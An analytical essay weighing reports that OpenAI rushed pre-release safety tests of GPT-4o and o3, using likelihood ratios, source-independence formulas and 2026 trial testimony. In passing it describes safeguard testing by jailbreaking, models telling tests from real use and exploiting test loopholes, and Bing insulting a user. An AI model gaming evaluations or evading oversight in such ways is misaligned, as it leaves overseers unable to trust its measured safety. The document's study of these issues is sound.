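# How much weight reports of rushed AI safety testing deserve as evidence of danger

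## What the reports claim and what they are used to prove

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities before releasing them to the public. Since 2024, employees and outside testers have told reporters, and later a court, that some companies rushed or skipped these tests. A rushed-testing report is any public claim, from staff, outside testers or documents, that a company shortened, skipped or under-resourced a model's safety tests to meet a deadline.

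The best-known reports concern OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its models GPT-4o (2024) and o3 (2025). Others have followed. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI published with each major launch, resigned in October 2026 and wrote in an essay that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by the commentator thezvi, reprinted part of the essay. A month later California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged a culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

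People cite such reports to show that a company handles its tests badly, that its models are dangerous, or both. Showing that the models are dangerous takes much more evidence, but the two claims are easy to confuse in a news story.

### What companies test for

Pre-release testing covers dangerous abilities, bad behaviour and weak safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes fairly fully how one company organises this testing. OpenAI looks for dangerous abilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's capacity to speed up AI research. It sets two thresholds in each area, High and Critical. A model counts as High in biology, for instance, if it could give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. The thresholds are based on a definition of severe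 harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

Capability tests come in two kinds, automated tests and "deep dives." Every model covered by the framework goes through the automated tests, and a score above a preset mark suggests that the model may have reached a threshold. The biology questions cover five stages of making a weapon, from idea to release, and include topics such as troubleshooting laboratory work. In the slower deep dives, human experts try to get dangerous help from the model, or an outside group runs a study in a real laboratory. OpenAI uses deep dives to check the automated results, or when its internal advisers want more evidence.

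In both cases, the testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, and they give it the best supporting software available, since a determined attacker would do the same. OpenAI still treats any one-time result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. This is one reason to care about the testing window, the calendar time testers have with a model before the release decision.

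Safeguards need separate tests. Testers try to "jailbreak" the model, which means wording requests so that it doesn't refuse them. They measure how often the monitoring software catches harmful requests, and try to open accounts without being detected. They also build situations in which the model could deceive someone or break out of its container, to see whether it behaves badly without being asked to.

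AI safety testing is not a mature science. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that reliable testing before release had become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has conceded that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval [test] behind it", in a post that Ryan described in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. Testing before release is not the only check, however. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, also covers containing models during research and monitoring models that only staff use.

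Outside evaluators are independent organisations that test a company's models or review its risk reports. Their access varies widely. In 2025 OpenAI promised to bring in third parties if it judged that a release needed deeper testing, but only "when available and feasible". By November 2026 it had signed agreements with four evaluators (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire), and ITPro reported that their access could include source code, training data and conversations with engineers.

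Independent reviews have limits too. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR what Anthropic had written about the danger of models acting against their developers' intentions. They worked only from the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

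### Who decides, and what the public gets to see

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group made up of company leaders reads the test results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then decides whether to release. Management can also decide without the group, though the board can reverse the decision. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) similarly gives the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, who report it to the board. At both companies, someone with strong commercial reasons to keep to a launch date makes, or helps make, the final decision on whether the tests were good enough. This makes reports of pressure believable, though it doesn't prove anything about a particular launch.

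Both documents are safety frameworks, which are a company's published rules on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. The rules have an "if-then" form. For example, if a model could help novices make a biological weapon, then the company adds specified protections. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Most of these commitments are voluntary, although California and the European Union now attach some legal duties to them. OpenAI (2026) explains in a separate document how it meets those duties.

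Companies write these rules and can change them. Anthropic has dropped an earlier pledge to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low regardless of what its competitors did. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026. Outsiders have also had trouble checking compliance. As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found few external assessments and no standard audits. However, Anthropic now promises a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its main procedures.

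The public mostly learns about testing from the system card (also called a model card), the document in which a company reports a model's safety tests. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the adoption of such cards as uneven. OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its tests, the results in each area and its reasons for release, but not the length of the testing window. Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it argues for a view of the overall danger rather than covering each release separately. Readers may well have to rely on an insider telling a journalist to learn whether testers had a month or a few days with a model.

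### Two claims that are easy to confuse

Reports of rushed safety testing claim that a company tests less carefully than it promised or than it should (the practice claim). People use them as evidence that the company's models are likely to cause severe harm (the risk claim).

A company can keep its promises and still test less than it should. For example, a framework that calls for outside testing only where the company sees a need lets the company skip that testing without breaking its word. The Decoder's article *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. It also included a response from Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of preparedness, who said automation had helped it strike "a good balance". Readers could agree on every date and headcount in such a story and still disagree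 about whether the testing was careless.

The gap between the practice claim and the risk claim is much wider. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in its framework that its models' "own limitations" had so far made them safe to release, because even without safeguards its most advanced models were not capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. Suppose that was right, and suppose, purely as an example, that OpenAI had promised its testers a month with a model and gave them a week. The testing would have been rushed, so the practice claim would be true, but the risk claim would be false because the model could not have caused severe harm even if nobody had tested it.

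A critic can fairly object that OpenAI knew its models were weak partly from its own tests, which are what is in dispute. But that objection only leaves open whether the models were dangerous, and anyone who claims they were still needs evidence of danger.

Good testing can also reveal dangerous capabilities. In September 2026, after gathering more evidence and running additional evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that a model called Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Whether severe harm is likely then depends on the safeguards around the model. The reassurance of 2025 no longer holds for cyberattacks, and a hurried test of a model like Astra would be more serious than a hurried test of its predecessors.

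Professional evaluators routinely keep the two judgements separate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### From reports to danger in four premises

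People who move from rushed-testing reports to the risk claim seldom write out the steps. The argument needs something like the following premises.

1. The reports are accurate. A source may misremember, hold a grudge, or have seen only one corner of the testing.
2. The reports are representative, so that the launches in the news resemble the company's other launches. People have a reason to ring a journalist about a chaotic launch and none to ring about a dull one.
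3. Shorter or less careful testing misses more hazards. Extra weeks may add little if the automated tests already catch most of what testers can catch, or if a model behaves so differently under test that nobody would have caught the rest.
4. Missed hazards lead to severe harm. The model may be too weak to do that much damage, or the company may spot the trouble after release and fix it in time.

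The argument from rushed testing to danger needs all four premises to hold. If a fairly sympathetic reader gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. For the practice claim, accuracy and representativeness are nearly enough, though one still needs a standard of care to measure the company against. At the same figures, those two premises have a 64% chance of both holding. The 41% is the probability that this argument for danger holds, not the probability that the models are dangerous, since they might be dangerous for reasons unrelated to how long they were tested.

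Companies also argue in chains of claims. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the case for low risk from misaligned models rests on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Each claim deserves the same scrutiny as those in the argument from rushed testing. Unlike in that argument, though, some claims can make up for the failure of others. Anthropic argues that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and separately that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. If the first claim were wrong, the second would still offer some protection.

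### How far one report should move a reader

Evidence usually shifts a belief without settling it, so treating each premise as either true or false is crude. The standard measure of the shift is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false.

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader thinks the practice claim about some company is as likely true as false, so the odds are 1 to 1. Then a report of rushed testing appears. The reader estimates that such a report had a 40% chance of appearing if the company tests carelessly and a 10% chance if it tests well, since even careful companies have disgruntled staff. The report is four times as likely if the company tests carelessly, so the odds become 4 to 1 and the probability rises from 50% to 80%. The same report would move a reader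 who started at 10% to about 31%.

If the likelihood ratio is 1, the evidence was equally probable whether or not the claim is true, and the odds don't change. If it is 1.1, a reader who started at 50% moves to about 52%, however gripping the evidence is. Details such as a named source, an angry quotation and a specific date can properly raise the ratio for the claim that testing was rushed, because they are hard to invent and easy to check. They do much less to raise it for the claim that the models are dangerous. If companies hurry because their rivals do, reports about a company with harmless models will contain the same angry quotations as reports about one with dangerous models.

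Invented numbers show the difference. Suppose that 55% of companies with dangerous models test carelessly, as do 45% of companies with harmless models, and that the report is evidence about danger only through what it reveals about testing. The report that raised the practice claim from 50% to 80% then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.13 for the risk claim, and raises it from 50% to 53%. Even complete proof of careless testing would raise it only to 55%. If the figures were instead 90% and 10%, the same report would raise the risk claim to 74%. A journalist's source can be entirely right about the rushed tests without knowing which pair of figures is closer to the truth.

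## Two reports and OpenAI's replies: GPT-4o in 2024 and o3 in 2025

OpenAI replied in detail to the two best-known reports of rushed testing and disputed surprisingly little in either. Both disagreements were mostly about whether the testing was good enough, and much less about how long it took.

### GPT-4o and the single week

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that some members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to speed through the tests on GPT-4o, which the company had released on 13 May. The story, which the Sun Journal reprinted, relied on three people who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation. One of them told the Post, "We basically failed at the process." The tests came from the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and GPT-4o was the company's first big chance to apply it. OpenAI invited staff to a launch party in San Francisco before testing had begun.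 Testers then fitted the evaluations into one week, despite complaints from employees.

The same story contains details that favour the company. Employees expected GPT-4o to pass. A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, said he had realised time would be tight and had talked to company leaders in April, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. In the weeks before the launch, the team held dry runs so that it could start testing as soon as it had the model. It also booked human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

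The fallback plan makes the party invitations weaker evidence that leaders meant to release the new version whatever the tests found. With a tested version in reserve, they could expect to launch something in May even if the new version failed its tests. But the plan could help only if a week of testing was enough to reveal a problem. The team had also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results, that the group would have limited time to analyse them.

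OpenAI's representative confirmed that testing took one week and called the timing "squeezed", so this point doesn't rest on the three anonymous critics alone. The two sides disagree about whether a week was enough. The representative said it was sufficient to complete the tests, and a spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners", although the launch had been stressful for its teams. The Post did not report which tests, if any, the team shortened or dropped to fit the schedule, or how long the advisers had with the results.

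Two former employees also made general complaints, which aren't evidence about GPT-4o in particular. William Saunders, a research engineer, said in a podcast interview that he had noticed a pattern of rushing safety work to meet shipping dates. He had resigned in February, so he can't have seen the week in question. Jan Leike, who helped lead a team working on the long-term dangers of AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was describing the company's culture and did not mention a particular set of tests.

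OpenAI published its own account of the testing, the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), in August, almost three months after the launch. According to the card, more than 100 outside "red teamers", people who try to make a model misbehave, worked on successive versions from early March to late June. They started about ten weeks before the launch, so OpenAI tested GPT-4o for much longer than a week. But they spent much of their effort on problems such as bias, impersonation and illegal sexual content, so their work does little to answer a complaint about the tests for catastrophic harm. They also kept working for weeks after the launch, which fits Held's statement that OpenAI held back some multimedia features while it continued its safety work.

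GPT-4o scored low in three of the framework's four risk categories and borderline medium in the fourth, persuasion. OpenAI's rules allowed release at medium or below, so the model passed, as employees had expected. But that result can't show that a week of testing was long enough, because it came from the disputed tests.

### o3: days of testing instead of months

The Financial Times published a broader complaint in April 2025, days before OpenAI released o3, a model for complex reasoning. Cristina Criddle's story, which Goldbach (2025) reposted in *Need Longer AI Testing Time*, drew on eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing. They said the tests had become less thorough and that staff and outside groups had too little time and too few resources. Some testers had less than a week with o3, whereas GPT-4's testers had six months before its 2023 release. One person testing o3 called the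 hurry "reckless".

Eight people supported the general complaint, but some details came from only one. For example, only one person, who had tested GPT-4, said that testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities two months into testing. Of the claims in the story, this one best supports the argument that short tests miss dangers, since a week of testing would have ended long before then. But the Financial Times did not say what the capabilities were or whether more intensive testing could have found them sooner.

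Other critics objected to OpenAI's methods. A former member of its technical staff said that the company ran safety tests on "checkpoints", earlier versions of a model that it later improved, rather than on the version it released. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, raised the company's commitment to fine-tune models, or train them further, on specialised material such as virology to see how dangerous they could become if misused. According to the story, OpenAI had done this only in a limited way, with an older and less capable model. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* added that the safety report for o3-mini, an earlier model, gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models.

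OpenAI replied that its evaluations took less time because it had made them more efficient, partly by automating tests. It argued that the field had no settled approach to fine-tuning and that its own methods were the best available to it. It also said that it tested its models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks, and that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to what it released.

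So OpenAI and its critics agree that testing took less time than it used to, and that some of it used earlier versions of the models. They disagree about whether testing became less thorough. The public still doesn't know how many testers had less than a week, or how much time OpenAI's own staff had.

Comparing six months with a few days may also overstate how much testing effort was lost. GPT-4's outside testers were mostly academics and other professionals with jobs elsewhere. Murgia (2023), in *OpenAI's red team*, reported that OpenAI hired about 50 of them and that each spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model over several months. Someone working full time could put in 40 hours in five days. But the longer period also let OpenAI retrain GPT-4 in response to what the testers found and then have them try again, which would be hard to do in a week. Testers who worked on national security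 told Murgia that the model's answers became considerably safer over those months.

Outside testers who spoke on the record partly support the Financial Times. In the system card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini, OpenAI wrote that METR's work on the two models spanned 15 days. This doesn't contradict the newspaper, which had said only that some testers had less than a week. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quoted METR as saying it had done its evaluation "in a relatively short time". METR also expected that more effort would have produced higher scores, so its results may have understated what o3 could do.

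The complaint about fine-tuning bears most directly on danger. OpenAI concluded that o3 did not reach the High threshold in any of its three risk areas. But it also wrote that several biology tests showed its models to be "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, an ability that would have put them over that threshold. A version of o3 with extra training in virology might have crossed it. OpenAI did test specially trained versions, including a "helpful-only" one that doesn't refuse requests. But removing refusals shows what a model can already do, while training it on specialist data could make it more capable.

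OpenAI published a new version of its framework on 15 April, within days of the story. According to the newsletter Obsolete, Adler welcomed the update overall but accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments by dropping its promise to test fine-tuned models in risky fields such as bioengineering. The change makes it easier for OpenAI to follow its own rules, but it doesn't show how a fine-tuned o3 would have scored.

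### How to weigh a denial

Companies defend their testing whether or not it was good, so a general assurance is weak evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a spokesperson would call the testing rigorous 95% of the time if it was and 90% of the time if it wasn't. The statement would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.06, which should barely change a reader's estimate of whether the testing was rigorous. Now suppose that a company would call its schedule "squeezed" in one such story out of five if its testers were short of time, and in one out of 50 if they had plenty. That admission would have a likelihood ratio of 10 for the claim that time was short. Readers can therefore learn more from what a reply concedes than from how firmly the company words it.

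A company can deny the reported fact outright, for example by saying that testers had a month and giving the dates. Such a denial is easy to check against emails, access logs or the testers' own records. OpenAI did not answer either story this way. Held's statement that it "didn't cut corners" rejected a description of the testing but did not contradict the one-week figure. After the Financial Times story, a spokesperson told Obsolete that the company's safety practices were still "really rigorous" and suggested that accounts of reduced testing weren't very fair, but OpenAI had already told the newspaper that the tests took less time.

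OpenAI came closest to a factual denial when it said that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the released model. It accepted that testers had worked on earlier versions but denied that the difference mattered. Running the same tests on both versions and publishing the scores side by side would help check this claim. The o3 system card offers some support for it, reporting that OpenAI ran a final round of automated tests on the versions it was about to launch and gave outside assessors both these and earlier versions. But METR's results came from earlier checkpoints, and two versions can get the same scores on automated tests while differing in ways the tests don't measure.

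A company can also accept the reported timetable and say the testing was sufficient, as the preparedness representative did for GPT-4o. The dispute is then about standards. The representative said the week was enough to complete the tests, which is a weaker claim than saying it was enough to find any serious danger, because a team can complete a plan that was too small. To check the reply, outsiders would need the original test plan, a record of the tests the team ran, and an independent view of how long such work should take.

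The drafters of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considered at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods, according to miclchen in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The code dates from July 2025, so OpenAI broke no rule with GPT-4o, but a five-day working week is a quarter of that minimum.

OpenAI's main reply about o3 was that it had replaced its old testing method with a better one. In saying this, it accepted that testing got shorter but denied that length is a good measure of care. It could well be right about that, since automated tests can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explained that advances in reasoning let OpenAI improve its models more often, and that it had built automated tests to "keep up with this faster cadence" while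 keeping in-depth testing by experts. OpenAI therefore also conceded that the pace of its releases had shaped how it tested.

The best check would be to use both methods on the same model. For instance, OpenAI could run its automated tests on the version of GPT-4 that outside experts first received, to see whether they catch the dangers that reportedly took people two months to find. A simpler check would be to publish how many hours experts spent on each model. Those hours should have held steady or risen if automation only took over routine work. If they also fell, the eight people's complaint about resources would look stronger.

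Finally, a company can promise to change. After GPT-4o, Held said OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future, and the representative said the team was rethinking its whole approach. Only OpenAI's later conduct can show whether it kept that commitment. A company that makes such a promise admits that its old practice fell short of what it wanted, but not necessarily that the testing was unsafe, because exhausted staff are reason enough to want a longer schedule. So OpenAI could call the week sufficient and promise more time in the same story without contradicting itself.

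### The promise of more time

Nine months after OpenAI promised its testers more time, it told the Financial Times that its tests were taking less time. The two statements may be compatible. Held gave no number, so "more time" could mean anything over the single week that GPT-4o had, whereas the newspaper compared with the six months that GPT-4 had. If OpenAI had spent three weeks testing o3 for catastrophic risks, it would have kept its promise and still cut testing sharply since 2023.

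The claim that staff also had only days is harder to reconcile with the promise. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it ran automated tests throughout o3's training, so its staff may have worked on the model for much longer than those final days. The start and end dates of the framework's tests on GPT-4o and o3 would show how long staff had.

More dates are available for outside testers. miclchen collected them from system cards and evaluators' reports, using the AI model Claude for the research and then making spot checks and corrections. These are some of the figures for models that OpenAI released after its promise:

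| Model | Release | Outside evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days by OpenAI's count, three weeks by METR's |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | two weeks |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR had six days with o1-preview, about two months after OpenAI made its promise. It had longer with o3 than with o1-preview or GPT-4.5, so comparing only GPT-4 with o3 leaves out the very short tests in between. METR's testing time grew during 2025 and then fell slightly. The 2026 figure comes from a different organisation that runs biology tests, so it may not be part of the same trend.

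The table can't prove that OpenAI broke its word, because Held was talking about the company's own process, for which the public has no comparable dates. It also doesn't show a lasting increase in testing time. In a July 2026 memo to staff, the chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote that "release cycles have come down greatly", according to the newsletter article *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*. That month some outside testers also said they were getting far less time before releases, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), which didn't name the companies involved. Shorter release cycles make it harder to give testers more time without delaying a launch, but they don't have to mean less testing for each model, since a company can test several models at once or start earlier in training.

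## How far anonymous sources can be trusted

The central claims in the Washington Post's story about GPT-4o and the Financial Times' story about o3 came from anonymous sources. The value of testimony depends on whether the person giving it was in a position to know and is being honest. Anonymity makes both harder to judge, but the testimony is still more than rumour.

### What readers lose and what they keep

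An unnamed source who lies risks much less than a named one, who could lose a job, a reputation or a lawsuit. Readers also can't check whether an unnamed critic now works for a competitor or was present during the tests. For reports about testing, not knowing what the source saw may matter more than not knowing who employs them, because a person "familiar with the testing" could have run the tests or only heard about them from someone else.

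To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a tester who took part in an evaluation has a 40% chance of complaining to a reporter if the testing was careless and a 4% chance if it was sound, which is a likelihood ratio of 10. Because gossip exaggerates, suppose someone who only heard about the testing has a 40% chance of complaining if it was careless and a 20% chance if it was sound, which is a ratio of 2. A reader who can't tell which of them is speaking, and thinks both equally likely, should average the chances, which gives 40% against 12%, or a ratio of about 3.3. If the reader first thought there was a 50% chance that the testing was careless, the complaint would raise it to 77%. It would have risen to 91% if the reader knew the source was a tester, and to 67% if the reader knew the source had only heard about the testing.

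The reporter usually knows who an anonymous source is, and can ask what the person saw and whether any documents support it. Many news organisations also have rules for using anonymous sources. The Associated Press, for example, accepts anonymous material only if it is information rather than opinion or speculation, is vital to the story and isn't available on the record. The source has to be in a position to know, and a manager has to learn the source's identity. The agency also routinely looks for a second source. Other outlets' rules differ, and readers can't see how strictly an editor applied them to a particular story.

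It is hard to say how often anonymous sources are right. Researchers commonly measure newspaper errors by sending published stories to the people named in them and asking what is wrong, but they can't do this with sources they can't identify. Cases in which an admission, a document or sworn testimony later confirmed or contradicted an anonymous claim are therefore unusually valuable, though they can't establish an accuracy rate.

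OpenAI's staff also had a good reason to stay anonymous. In June 2024, nine current and former employees accused the company of recklessness and secrecy, in a New York Times story reprinted by NZ Herald. The current employees among them withheld their names for fear of retaliation. OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign a promise never to criticise it, or risk losing their vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher who refused to sign, said his shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares and would drop the clause. Even so, honest critics had as much to lose as dishonest ones, so anonymity was only weak evidence against a critic's claims.

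### Why eight sources may count as two

Reporters often state how many people they spoke to, but how much that number strengthens a report depends on whether the sources reached their views independently. Agreement among eight testers who worked separately would be powerful evidence. If all eight were repeating one colleague's complaint, they would add little to what that colleague could have told the reporter alone.

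A standard formula in statistics converts a number of related sources into the number of independent ones that would be worth as much:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of sources and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors. The correlation is 0 if the sources make mistakes independently and 1 if they are all wrong together.

The formula comes from averaging. Suppose n people each estimate something, each person's error has variance σ² (a measure of how widely the errors spread), and any two people's errors have correlation ρ. The average of their estimates then has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, while the average of m independent estimates has variance σ²/m. The two are equal when m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), which is the effective number of sources. For eight sources with ρ = 0.5, this is 8/(1 + 7 × 0.5) = 8/4.5, or about 1.8.

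| Sources | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 8 | 4.7 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 25 | 25 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

The effective number of independent sources can never exceed 1/ρ, however many people the reporter interviews. With ρ at 0.5 the ceiling is 2, and eight sources already count as about 1.8, so going from eight to 25 adds almost nothing. If each source alone had a likelihood ratio of 3, eight independent sources would have a combined ratio of 3⁸, or about 6,600, whereas 1.8 sources would have a ratio of about 7. These figures are a rough guide, since the formula is for averages of numbers and most testimony isn't numerical.

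Sources sometimes agree because they are right, so agreement doesn't always indicate a high correlation between their errors (ρ). Eight people who watched a test take a week will all say it took a week because it did. They are much more likely to share an error about whether a week was enough. ρ is therefore probably low for dates and headcounts and higher for judgments like "reckless", so having many sources supports a story's facts more than its judgments.

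Nobody has measured ρ for the staff of an AI company, but some things would clearly raise it. People on one team complain to each other, and they may have learned about a launch from the same few messages. They may also share a worldview. Some of the former employees in the New York Times story had ties to effective altruism, a movement that has come to worry that AI threatens human existence, and people who already expect disaster may interpret a hurried week the same way.

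The correlation ρ would be lower if the sources came from separate teams, and lower still if some were outside testers with a different employer. Suppose that four of the eight sources were OpenAI staff and four were outside testers, with ρ at 0.5 within each group and zero between the groups. Each group would then count as 1.6 independent sources, and all eight together as 3.2. Confirmation from a source with an interest in denying the claim helps even more, as when OpenAI's representative confirmed that GPT-4o's testing took a single week.

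### The release in India

One accusation about a skipped review began as hearsay and was later partly admitted. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that in 2022 Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo said he had heard that Microsoft did this without approval from the deployment safety board, a joint body of the two companies that was supposed to review new models for major risks. He also said the board later learned of the tests from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

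Kokotajlo gave his name, but whoever told him about the missing approval stayed anonymous, so readers had no way to judge what the original source knew. A named Microsoft spokesman, Frank Shaw, contradicted him, saying that the India tests hadn't used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. OpenAI never denied the reported facts as flatly in the disputes over GPT-4o and o3.

Shaw's denial was wrong. Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. A reader who trusted the denial over the second-hand claim because only the denial came from a named spokesman would have been wrong. One case doesn't show that companies' denials are usually false.

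Some of the evidence came from people outside OpenAI. Futurism reported that by late November 2022, people testing the chatbot in India were complaining about it on Microsoft's question-and-answer forum. According to Fortune (2023), the chatbot told a user in India named Gupta, "You are irrelevant and doomed." These users didn't share office gossip with Kokotajlo's informants, so any errors in their accounts were close to independent of errors in his. Their accounts support his claim that Bing was behaving strangely, but they couldn't have known which model they were talking to or whether a safety board had approved it.

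The missing approval came up again in May 2026, when Rosie Campbell testified under oath that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the board evaluated it. Campbell had worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, which prepared for AI as capable as humans. TechCrunch reported her testimony in *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Microsoft has dated the board's review process to 2021, so the companies can't easily argue that the process didn't exist yet. The oath gave Campbell a stronger reason not to lie, but anything she had learned from colleagues was still secondhand.

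Campbell also said the model did not present a huge risk. She objected because the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". Campbell had left OpenAI after it dissolved her team, and she was testifying for its opponent, so she had no obvious reason to understate the danger. Her evidence supports the claim about the company's practice in this case but counts against the claim about risk.

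### What witnesses said under oath

Campbell testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded. Musk accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich insiders. Several people who had been close to disputes over safety reviews testified under oath at the trial.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave the most specific evidence. She said in a recorded deposition that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had told her the legal department had decided that GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, did not need to go before the deployment safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether Altman was telling the truth. Murati had checked at the time with the general counsel, Jason Kwon, who replied on Slack that he was confused about where Altman had got that impression. His reply supports her account that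 the lawyers had given no such clearance, but it doesn't settle whether Altman lied or misunderstood them.

Tasha McCauley, a former board member, also testified that Altman had wrongly claimed legal clearance for GPT-4 Turbo. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* linked that claim to a launch in India, apparently confusing it with the Bing tests of the year before. So readers can get a garbled account even of sworn testimony from a named witness.

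According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026), Helen Toner, another former board member, learned from screenshots on Twitter that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. She called making AI models "more like alchemy than chemistry" and said there was no clear-cut way to test them for safety. She also said that the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, which criticizes the early reviews but acknowledges that they improved.

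These witnesses were far from independent on the question of Altman's honesty. Toner testified that Murati and Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, had supplied the documentation behind the board's decision to fire Altman in 2023, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. Sutskever had also emailed McCauley a description of dozens of pages of examples. Treating Murati, Toner and McCauley as three separate witnesses to a pattern of dishonesty would therefore count some of the same material more than once. But Toner learned of the ChatGPT launch firsthand, and Murati was describing a conversation she had taken part in, so those parts of their evidence are independent.

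Because the witnesses were named, lawyers and readers could examine their interests. Murati now runs her own AI start-up. But she also said she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), which makes simple hostility a poor explanation for her testimony. Shivon Zilis, a former board member, described the board's "extreme concern" at not hearing about the ChatGPT launch in advance. She works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. If Zilis had spoken to a newspaper anonymously, readers would not have known about these ties to Musk.

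Under cross-examination, Campbell agreed that OpenAI probably needed significant funding to reach its goal of building human-level AI. She also said that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company. Campbell had signed the 2023 letter calling for Altman's return. She said she did so because she feared OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety.

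Musk stood to gain from anything that held OpenAI back, since xAI competes with it. He testified that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk" and agreed that xAI had that risk too, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. A rival who sues will look for the most damaging witnesses available, so there is reason to doubt that their evidence gives a balanced picture of OpenAI. But that is a weak reason to think that Murati invented a conversation.

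On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits, Fortune (2026) reported. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims, according to DW. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The jurors never reached OpenAI's argument that Musk had hired away its staff to build a rival and that this should count against him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

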